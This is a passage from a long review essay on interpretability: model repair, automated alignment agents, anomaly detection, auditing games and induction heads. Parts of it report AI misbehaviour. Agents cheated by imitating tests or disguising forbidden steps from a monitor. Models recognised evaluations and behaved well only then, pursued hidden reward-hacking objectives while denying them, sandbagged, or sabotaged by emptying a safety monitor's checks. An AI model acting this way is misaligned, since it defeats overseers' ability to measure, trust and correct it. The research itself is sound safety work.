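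Since January 2026, people working on the puzzle online have described more of this network. One found that a simple formula predicts almost exactly what four of the neurons receive from the rest. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Nobody appears to have turned these descriptions into the accuracy estimate ARC asked for.

### Repairs that a reader guided

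In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used human judgement to repair a trained model. They built a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies, using the activations of a 70-million-parameter language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training answer right by detecting either profession or gender. It mostly learned gender. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9%.

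Their method, SHIFT, begins with an automatic search for the sparse-autoencoder features that contribute most to the classifier's answers. The search estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the output, and it found 67 features. The researchers then examined the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set these 55 to zero, and in a second version they also retrained the classifier on the original, biased data.

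| Classifier | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Profession, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Restricted to a list of concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Without the 55 neurons most tied to gender | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Without the 55 features most tied to gender | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
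| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the group it handled worst, out of four groups such as male nurses. With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers could not try SHIFT with single neurons instead of features, because they could interpret essentially none of them.

The rows for the neurons and features "most tied to gender" show how much the person reading the features contributed. In those rows, an algorithm chose what to remove, using balanced data labelled for gender. When it chose among features, average accuracy was the same as with human judgement, but accuracy on the worst group was lower. Reading the features therefore took the place of labelled data.

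This limits how much an explanation nobody has read could help fix the classifier. An algorithm could find all the features that drive the classifier's answers, but gender and profession both predict the label perfectly in the training data, so the data gives the algorithm no basis for choosing between them. Somebody has to supply the information that the classifier should predict profession. A few labelled biographies of male nurses might be enough, or an AI judge might be able to supply it. Marks and colleagues designed the experiment with harder cases in mind, where a model could learn either to behave well or to win its overseer's approval, and the available training data cannot distinguish the two.

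Concept ablation fine-tuning, a technique from 2025, uses the same kind of judgement earlier. People pick out directions in the activations that stand for concepts they don't want the model to use. The training procedure then removes those directions during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn its new task without them.

The cause is much harder to guess in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with security holes, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in a field such as health, law or car maintenance. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

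To find the cause, the researchers compared the activations of sparse-autoencoder features before and after the bad training. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active, steered the original model with each, and had another model grade the answers for malice. This left ten features that caused misaligned answers when added to the original model and reduced such answers when subtracted from the misaligned copies. They looked at what the features stood for only after this selection. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were related to sarcasm.

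This suggested that training on bad advice strengthens a language model's tendency to imitate characters who would give such advice, including their other habits. A model learns to imitate these and many other kinds of character from its original training text. Nobody could have inferred this explanation from the training examples, which contained nothing about robbing banks.

The discovery also provided an earlier warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good ones in various proportions, misaligned answers appeared once a quarter of the health examples, or three quarters of the code examples, were bad. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% were bad, while tests for misalignment still gave a score of zero. An algorithm could pick out this feature by its effect on graded answers and track it without anyone knowing that it represents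 villains. But knowing what the feature represents gave people a reason to expect the warning to work elsewhere.

The most effective repair was a little more training on good data. Wang and colleagues took the copy that became misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using a similar number of examples of correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%. They could have tried this without knowing about the toxic persona feature. Subtracting the feature also suppressed misaligned answers, so the mechanism provided a second way to repair the model.

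Retraining with health advice seems to have left part of the fault in place, since the resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that training on an unrelated subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading, while training on the original subject does more to reverse what the model learned. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level when the retraining ended.

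Later work supports the finding about steering but makes the explanation less certain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that steering single features returned misaligned versions of four open-weight models almost to their normal behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that the training shifts the model towards darker characters and also damages its ability to keep characters apart. If that is right, people could largely correct the fault even though their account of its cause was incomplete.

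### Repairs that needed no account of the cause

Locating a fault in a neural network doesn't always show which part to change, whereas a programmer who finds a faulty line with a debugger also knows which line to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact shows where to edit it, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

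The researchers located each fact by a method called causal tracing. Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 92%. If they add random noise to its representation of "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.1%. They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carry the fact. To edit a fact, they changed the weights in a single layer so that the model would give a chosen false answer, and they measured how far that answer's probability rose towards 100%.

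Tracing where a model stores a fact barely helped predict whether an edit to that fact would succeed. At the layer that editors normally use, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. The editing method succeeded almost completely in nearly every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

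Hase and colleagues then redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing results were now somewhat related to editing success, but always editing the same early-to-middle layers would still have worked better than using tracing to choose where to edit. This counts against the crude diagnosis of finding which layer carries a fact. A mechanistic explanation would go much further by also showing how later layers use what they receive, and might therefore predict which edits will work.

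The best evidence on a wider range of faults comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents a list of ten faults and let them choose how to train the faults away. The faults were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), giving in to jailbreaks, and following instructions hidden in documents. The agents worked on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

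The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each fault, five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey written by other agents. An agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents could see one another's scores before trying again. They were not allowed to train the model on answers from a stronger model or on any test questions.

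The score for each test was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a test has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had three to five tests for each fault, and they tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. This mean is zero if any test fails to improve. The evaluation rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. According to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, with an average of 85% for deception.

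Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety research up to eight hours each to suggest ideas on seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people could not test and revise their proposals, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck may have raised its score. The researchers do not treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows what a long search can add to a first guess, but it does not establish that the agents had better ideas.

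In a second, more informative comparison, the researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and another 30 from whatever the agents chose. The two groups did about equally well. For this kind of fault, the human starting idea seems to have added nothing that a search could not find.

The procedure judged methods by their scores, so agents did not have to establish why a model was sycophantic or deceptive. But some of the methods came from earlier research into the internals of models. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary training with edits to the direction in the activations that controls refusal, which interpretability researchers had identified in 2024. For sycophancy, they used steering to make the model produce better examples for its own training. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4%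 to 20.7%. They tried this only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, it is a reason not to count these repairs as work done entirely without understanding, because some of the tools came from partial understanding of other models, even though nobody diagnosed the particular model being repaired.

Repairing a model by score also depends heavily on the score being reliable. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better result by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden step from the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. But if an agent cheated successfully, people who judged repairs only by the score would have no independent reason to doubt the repair.

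The agents also worked on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, had about 60 hours to reduce all ten faults in it at once. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The scores came from the same auditing tool whose results Sonnet was trying to improve, and they covered only those ten faults, so they don't show that 2,400 examples can replace the usual training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak with little human help.

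### Do the repairs hold when conditions change?

Gao would reply to results like these that a repair can work today for reasons nobody knows and stop working tomorrow. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares such repairs to fixing a program by flipping settings that sound relevant until the problem goes away. Anyone who has done this, he writes, knows how brittle the fix can be. He is claiming both that repairs made without understanding are more likely to fail when something changes and that nobody will see the failure coming.

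Understanding doesn't guarantee a lasting repair either. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, accept that interpretation has sometimes helped people fix models. For example, medical experts improved a model's readings of knee X-rays by correcting the concepts it used. But many of the features that researchers identify affect several behaviours at once, work on some inputs but not on similar ones, or are only one of several equally good explanations for the same behaviour. They argue that such a feature is not a stable part like a line of code, so interpreting a model is not like using a debugger. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations but that did not carry over to ordinary web text.

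SHIFT could easily have run into this problem. If a reader sees only biographies in which every nurse is a woman, a feature for "nurse" looks the same as a feature for "woman". Marks and colleagues avoided this by interpreting the features on a large collection of general text. Their balanced test also changed the conditions, since it included male nurses and female professors, who were absent from the classifier's training data. The repair held, but they tested it on only one small classifier and one kind of change.

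Hase and colleagues also scored their edits on two simpler checks. An edit that changes the answer to "Paris is located in" should also change the answer to "Paris is situated in", but it should not change the answer for Marseille. Tracing was no better at predicting success on these measures. The checks can show whether an edit is too narrow or too broad as soon as somebody makes it.

Of the repairs made without a diagnosis, those by the automated researchers were tested the most. On a test the agents had never seen, models repaired with the leading method did better than the unrepaired model for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool that acts out adversarial conversations with a model, and the repaired models did better for almost every fault and length of conversation. The methods also worked when applied afresh to models up to 4.7 times larger, although this doesn't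 test whether any one repaired model stays repaired. So a repair can hold under moderately new conditions even if nobody has established the cause.

Some results in the same study support Gao. When the agents improved a model on only one test, the improvement did not generalize. The researchers also ran agents that could use only methods an AI judge considered novel. These methods matched or beat the usual ones on the scores the agents were trying to raise. In the Petri conversations, the novel methods worked much better than the usual ones against power seeking but worse against sycophancy, a difference that did not show in the scores. Across runs, however, higher scores tended to go with better Petri results.

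The most important change of conditions is further training, because developers keep training models after they have corrected a fault. Chen and colleagues say they did not test whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Wang and colleagues followed their repaired model only while the corrective training continued. There is good reason to worry about the effects of later training. OpenAI trained an internal version of GPT-4o to answer every request, and this version turned out to recommend suicide to users who had not raised the subject. It did so more often after Wang and colleagues trained it further on harmless text written by people. Emergent misalignment also shows that training on a few thousand examples about one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others.

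None of these studies repairs one copy of a model based on a known cause and another copy by trial and error, and then gives both the same further training. Gao's first claim is therefore plausible but untested here. The studies are evidence against a strong version of it, in which a repair made without a diagnosis fails as soon as the questions change.

A recent example illustrates his second claim, about warning. Anthropic investigated the behaviour of its models after a series of cybersecurity incidents in 2026 and could not identify a single root cause. It found that the biased reasoning involved had become less common in its newer models, and it suspects, with some evidence, that changes to its training environments are responsible. If the suspicion is wrong, a later change to training could bring the behaviour back, and Anthropic would not know in advance which change to avoid. It has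 added tests for the behaviour, but they can detect a return only after it has happened.

A developer might get some of the missing warning for a specified failure by using an unread explanation to re-estimate the failure rate after every round of training. If the estimate rose, the developer could stop and try a different repair without knowing why it had risen.

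## Who notices a failure that nobody thought to specify?

An algorithm can re-estimate a failure rate after every round of training only if somebody has defined the failure. If the model does something harmful that isn't on the developer's list of failures, no estimate covers it, and the model passes however good the explanation is.

A person who reads part of the mechanism might accidentally find a failure that nobody specified. Someone who wants to know why the model writes good code might find a feature that is active only when a human is going to review the code. Even if nobody had thought to test for this, the reader would immediately find it worrying, because they know how people behave when the boss is watching. The case for a human reader rests on the assumption that people who look at a mechanism sometimes see things they weren't looking for, and know enough about the world to recognise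 which ones matter.

Developers could broaden their list of failures to include any output that a careful person would object to, and let an AI judge stand in for that person. This would cover many failures that nobody has named, but it would miss those that leave no trace in the outputs the judge sees. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the judge will find nothing to object to. An algorithm with a good enough explanation of the model could estimate how it behaves when it doesn't think it is in a test, but somebody would first have to think to ask for this estimate.

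### What an alarm leaves open

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require a list of failures, since developers need only supply examples of good behaviour. This is the best reply to the argument about unspecified failures, but an alarm shows only that the mechanism differed from the one behind those examples. The output may still be harmless, as in Christiano's example of the flooded vault.

The number of false alarms matters a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a model handles a million episodes a day, where an episode is one conversation or one task. In one of them it does something seriously wrong, and the detector flags it. The detector also flags 0.1% of the harmless episodes:

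999,999 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Each alarm therefore has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms take about 167 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people. Nearly all of them will find nothing each day, which makes it hard to stay attentive. To cut false alarms to one a day, the detector would have to flag only one in a million harmless episodes.

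A stricter detector also misses more failures. The best detectors that Johnston and colleagues built from trusted questions alone averaged 0.85 on Mistral. If the anomaly scores of normal and faulty answers follow bell curves of equal width, such a detector would catch only about 5% of the faulty answers when set to flag 0.1% of the normal ones. So the assumption that the detector catches the one real failure was optimistic.

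An algorithm could reduce the work by grouping the alarms by mechanism. Perhaps 900 of the 1,000 have the same cause, such as a new file format that a large customer has started to use. A reviewer could look at two or three of these and dismiss the rest. Nobody has to understand the mechanism for this to work, so the algorithm could use an explanation that no human has read. Most of the remaining 100 alarms will also be harmless, but somebody still has to decide which ones are.

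Without a readable account of the mechanism, the reviewer knows only the input, the output and that something unusual happened in between. That is enough to recognize the failure if the model deleted a log file that nobody told it to delete, but not if the output looks fine and only the reason behind it is bad.

### How Anthropic found out that a model recognised its tests

Anthropic looked for this kind of problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model it released in September 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which reports the model's safety tests, describes an audit of the model's internals before release. To Anthropic's knowledge, this was the first such audit of a frontier language model.

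One test used 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, in which the model works as an agent and has an opportunity to do something wrong. In one, it can delete audit files that link its recommendations of certain vendors to payments it receives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, while the earlier Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%.

Two observations cast doubt on this perfect score. The first was plain to anyone who read the model's answers. In more than 80% of the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario looked like a test, and such remarks had become more common during training. Models rarely do anything harmful after making such a remark. Anthropic could have discarded the answers that contained these remarks and scored the rest, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

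The other observation came from inside the model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare snapshots of the model from early and late in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. An algorithm then ranked the autoencoder's features by how much more active they had become. Nothing in this procedure specified tests or any other failure to look for, so it would have turned up whatever had changed most.

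On the honeypots, the top-ranked feature was active on false statements and made-up terms, and it made words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely. Related features, including one for fictional content and one for discussions of AI safety, ranked high on other tests of misbehaviour. For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features while the model was reading the scenario, before it wrote anything, so the features couldn't have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

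The same top ten for the honeypots included features for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colon after a field name in a data file. A language model had written most of the labels, but the researchers wrote their own for the four features they went on to study, so a person had evidently looked at these and thought them important. The algorithm could identify which features had grown, but a person had to know what the honeypots were for to see that "fake" was a problem and the colon wasn't. An algorithm that checked only the rate of misbehaviour would have counted a rate of zero as a success.

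Anthropic then tested whether the model's sense that a scenario was fake affected its behaviour. The researchers chose 14 directions in the activations that might represent this sense. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features. The other four were simpler. To get each one, the researchers gave the model two contrasting prompts, for example one describing an AI in a simulated test and one describing an AI talking to a user, and subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's. They then reran the honeypots while steering the model away from each direction in turn.

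Steering along any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often. With some directions it also began to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios, though for most of the 14 the rate was between 0% and 5%. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten randomly chosen features at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved, so the disturbance from steering doesn't explain the misbehavior on its own.

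In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that would incriminate it, and did not mention a test. With one direction suppressed, it deleted them. This suggests the model may have recognised the test without saying so and behaved well partly for that reason, though Anthropic points out that suppressing the direction could also have impaired its reasoning.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes the episode as one where the tests had stopped measuring alignment and people who work with model internals repaired them. The team titles one of its lessons "Partial understanding sufficed". The researchers had a very incomplete idea of what was happening in the model, and their best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts. Anthropic also writes that it does not yet understand the mechanism.

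But Anthropic interprets the result more cautiously than Google DeepMind does. Even at 8–9%, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4, so recognising tests explains only part of its improvement. In a test of research sabotage, steering raised the rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool anybody, and suspects that recognising a test may simply remind it of its principles.

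The 8% figure is the worst result from 14 interventions, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to get large effects without making the model incoherent. The figure shows that the zero was unreliable, but it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

The case gives limited support to the argument for a human reader, because evaluation awareness was already a known concern and the model had expressed it in most of its answers. Reading the internals added evidence that the model recognised the evaluation before it wrote anything, and gave the researchers something to suppress. Now that people know about the problem, they can specify it. Even if nobody has read the explanation of a later model, its developer could use it to ask how the model's behaviour would change if it treated every input as real. The developer would need a human reader only for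 the next problem that nobody had thought to specify.

### Games with a hidden fault

It is hard to measure how good people are at noticing unspecified failures, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed. An auditing game avoids this problem by having one group of researchers put a fault into a model and another group, which doesn't know what the fault is, try to find it.

In 2025 Anthropic gave four teams a language model with a hidden objective. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people would like them. Anthropic had trained its language model on documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend a film or use needless decimal places. The language model learned to exploit these quirks, for example by explaining photosynthesis and then suggesting a documentary.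 It also learned to deny doing this.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Reading the model's internals was only one of the available methods. Auditors could also get some information by making the model speak in another role. It revealed something about the quirks in 11.4% of samples when completing a text about an AI assistant, and in 1.2% when writing the user's next message. So the three teams' success doesn't show that anyone needed to read the mechanism. Anthropic later had AI agents replay the game many times, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the keys to winning were interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data, which has nothing to do with the mechanism.

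*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a copy of the game's model made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The copy's outputs were less informative than the original's. After it was trained to conceal its objective, they revealed almost nothing about that objective, even when the model played another role. But one sparse-autoencoder feature was active when the model recommended a film, when it added a needless decimal place, and when it put a country's population in brackets. These habits have nothing obvious in common, so a single feature active during all of them is a strong hint that they share a cause.

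An auditor might not have recognized the feature's significance, though. In the original Llama model, the same feature is active mainly on technical text, including chemistry and machine learning, and an auditor relying on that description could easily have passed over it. The researchers already knew the objective when they found the feature. They did not run a game with the copy and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

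Other games have used models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Auditors who could only query the models couldn't identify which ones were sandbagging. In such cases auditors need some other source of evidence, though it doesn't have to come from a mechanism that people can read.

*AuditBench* turned the game into a benchmark of 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. One model flatters every user. Another favours Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An AI agent played the auditor so that the researchers could repeat each investigation 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and won if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

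| What the auditor could use | Investigations won (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat, plus many varied texts for the model to complete | 58.0 |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote as the user | 53.2 |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words were supplied | 51.6 |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools all worked from the model's outputs, with a second AI model writing a wide variety of prompts. Tools that used the model's internals did worse, and whether they helped depended on how the researchers had hidden the behaviour. When the model had learned its behaviour from documents and had only the milder training in concealment, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because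 it made models produce false confessions, which the auditor wasted time investigating.

Sparse autoencoders were of little use overall, but they helped in one case. A model had been trained to criticize AI regulation, and did so only when the conversation turned to particular laws. An auditor with only chat found this in one run out of 16. With the sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw active features for AI governance and for criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behavior in eight runs out of 16. Two of the tools that worked from outputs did better, with 15 out of 16.

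The benchmark is a fair test of tools for finding faults that show in a model's behaviour. The researchers checked that each of the 56 models displays its hidden behaviour in a good share of suitable conversations, which favours methods that try many prompts, because an auditor who tries enough of them has a chance of seeing it. The benchmark provides little evidence about faults that no practical number of prompts would bring out, where reading a mechanism should have its greatest advantage. Sheshadri and colleagues add that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces inside it than a fault that arises by itself, so the benchmark may also have made the internal tools' task somewhat easier.

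In another game, a person noticed what an automatic summary had lost. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions for comparison. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations, scored them and wrote reports. Its reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models and got all five right.

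Bowman did it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. In one, an engineer asks the model to repair a safety monitor that keeps crashing, and the model stops the crashes by emptying the lists of suspicious behaviour that the monitor looks for. The automated auditor had flagged nearly all such conversations individually, but averaging them with thousands of others, many of which contained milder oddities, hid them. A score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful to Bowman, although it doesn't refer to sabotage.

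This is good evidence for keeping a person in the process, but Bowman relied on what the models wrote and did, and nobody had to look inside them. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, and Bowman, unlike a real auditor, knew to look for sabotage.

### Finding a concept and using one

The mixed record of sparse autoencoders makes more sense if we treat discovery as a separate task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good at finding concepts the researcher didn't have in mind, even if they are worse at acting on concepts the researcher already has.

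The disappointing results come from the second kind of task. Across 113 classification problems, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used sparse-autoencoder features did no better than those that used the model's raw activations. A researcher who wants a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge gets better results by asking it to, or by fine-tuning it, than by increasing the activation of the matching feature. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a sparse autoencoder loses some information when it approximates the original activations, and there are already good methods for a concept that somebody can name.

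Those methods all require someone to name the failure first. A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of candidate features without anyone naming them, and an algorithm can then pick out the ones that meet some criterion. In one study, researchers looked at the features that were active after a language model had written the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". They found one for "rabbit", the word that would end the second line, which showed that the model had planned its rhyme in advance. In another study, researchers searched the data that developers use to teach models what people prefer, and found that the people rating answers often favoured toxic ones. Training on such data would teach a model a fault that nobody had specified.

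Google DeepMind found a similar division in its own work with sparse autoencoders. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Attempts to use the autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also went badly. However, they did help uncover things that nobody had predicted, such as features that show whether a model has learned facts about a particular person or place. The team still reduced its work on them because it didn't think the benefits justified the field's effort. It therefore disagrees with Peng and colleagues mostly about the value of discovery, which is high for someone worried about unspecified failures.

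Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher didn't know it was the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar. Everybody knows what "fake" means, but researchers had to compare snapshots to learn that this concept had grown in Sonnet 4.5. Such discoveries are easy to check, because once people have the concept, they can look for it directly without the sparse autoencoder. But relying on familiar concepts also limits what people can discover. If a failure comes from a pattern that matches no human concept, a reader will find either no label for it or a misleading one. An algorithm that uses the explanation without anyone reading it may have a better chance of flagging the failure.

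### What readers miss

A person can study an explanation of a model's decision and still miss the model's fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted faults in training data so that models trained on it relied on a signal unrelated to the task. They then tested whether explanations of the models' decisions would reveal this reliance to someone who didn't already know the signal.

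The study tested three common kinds of explanation. Feature attribution marks the parts of an input that contributed most to a decision. Concept activation measures how much a decision depends on a concept that the user chooses. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a decision. All three were ineffective when the user didn't already know what signal to look for, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

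The weakness is clearest for concept activation, since a user who has never thought of blur won't test for it. A map of important pixels may highlight the background of a photograph without showing that the blur is what matters. Adebayo and colleagues also found that attribution sometimes suggested that a model relied on an irrelevant signal when it didn't, so people reading such explanations would raise false alarms as well as miss real faults. By comparison, the people who used SHIFT to correct the classifier of professors and nurses had an easy task, because they knew that it should predict profession and could reject anything irrelevant to that.

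*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the finding is. According to its subtitle, some explanations of this type may be effective for detecting unknown signals. It also proposes a common method for comparing all types, which the field lacks. Both papers concern older methods that, unlike mechanistic explanations, don't trace a model's computation step by step. The earlier finding is therefore a warning about readers in general, but weaker evidence about people who study features and circuits.

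*AuditBench* contains a similar failure with newer tools, though here the reader was an AI agent. One of its models cheats on programming problems it can't solve by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue. But the agent asked the model some general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

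## Does what is learned about one model carry over to the next?

Even someone who fully understood one model would soon have to deal with its successor. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao argues that safety work needs knowledge that still applies to later models. He thinks every approach to alignment has to cope with the differences between current and future systems, and that many of the more pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point. The commenter who told him that full human understanding is unattainable agreed with him on this, and thought many of the research directions he favours were more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

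ARC's plan implies that lessons about one model don't have to apply to the next. If an algorithm searches for an explanation alongside every training run, each new model comes with its own explanation, and only the search method has to carry over. Similarly, a hospital can test a patient's blood without knowing what was wrong with the previous patient, as long as the test works on both.

This is a good answer for a model that already exists, but developers make some of their most important decisions before there is a model to explain. They choose the data, training method and architecture, and then commit months of computing time. Suppose a developer is choosing between two training methods and worries that one encourages deception. It could train a small model with each method, find an explanation for each, and compare the estimated rates of deception. But it would then have to assume that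 the large model will resemble the small one, which is the kind of assumption the reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

Developers can sometimes apply what they learn from one model to the next without understanding either model's mechanism. They routinely predict a large model's average error by fitting a curve to the errors of smaller ones, although nobody can derive the curve from the models' mechanisms. They could predict a failure rate in the same way, by estimating it for smaller models and extending the trend. The prediction would be useful as long as the trend stayed smooth, but without some idea of the mechanism, developers would have little warning of a sudden change.

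The search method might also not work on a new architecture. In ARC's contest, deduction beat sampling on wide networks and lost to it on deep ones. A developer could check the method's estimates against sampled frequencies for common events, but not for the one-in-a-billion failures that make deduction attractive. For those failures, somebody would have to judge whether the method's assumptions still hold.

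### Induction heads, from transformers to other architectures

The best-documented finding to carry over concerns the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. If a text mentions an invented person called Ada Quillfeather and later repeats "Ada", a transformer will probably continue with "Quillfeather", though it never saw the name in training. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this behaviour. One copies information about each word into the position of the word after it, so the position of "Quillfeather" now holds a record that "Ada" came before. When "Ada" appears again, the other head searches for positions with that record, finds "Quillfeather" and makes it more likely as the next word. Researchers call this second head an induction head. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

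*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In 34 transformers, they found that it improved suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models their evidence was mainly correlational, and they called the overall case preliminary and indirect.

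Later that year the finding helped researchers design a state-space model, an alternative to the transformer. A state-space model updates a running summary of fixed size as it reads a text, instead of looking back at every earlier token. It needs less computation to process long texts, but early versions were worse at language than transformers. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) examines this gap using two artificial tasks. In one, named after induction heads, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In the other, it has to remember several pairs and supply the partner of a given item. On the induction task, where guessing scores 5%, two-layer versions of the existing designs S4D and Gated State Spaces scored 35.6% and 6.8%, while attention scored 100%.

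The new design, H3, scored 100% on the induction task and 99.8% on the other task. One part keeps a short window of recent tokens, and another carries information across the whole text. Multiplying their outputs lets the model look things up approximately. The two attention heads do something close to this with different components. On ordinary web text, H3 nearly matched a transformer of the same size.

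According to the survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), H3 was the first model to close most of the gap in language modeling between state-space layers and attention. About a year later, designers replaced its fixed construction with one that depends on the input, as in the Mamba architecture. The test lasted longer than the design, since Mamba's designers, like H3's, used an induction task. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts cites H3 and a later model called BASED as evidence that interpretability leads to better models.

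### What the finding did not predict

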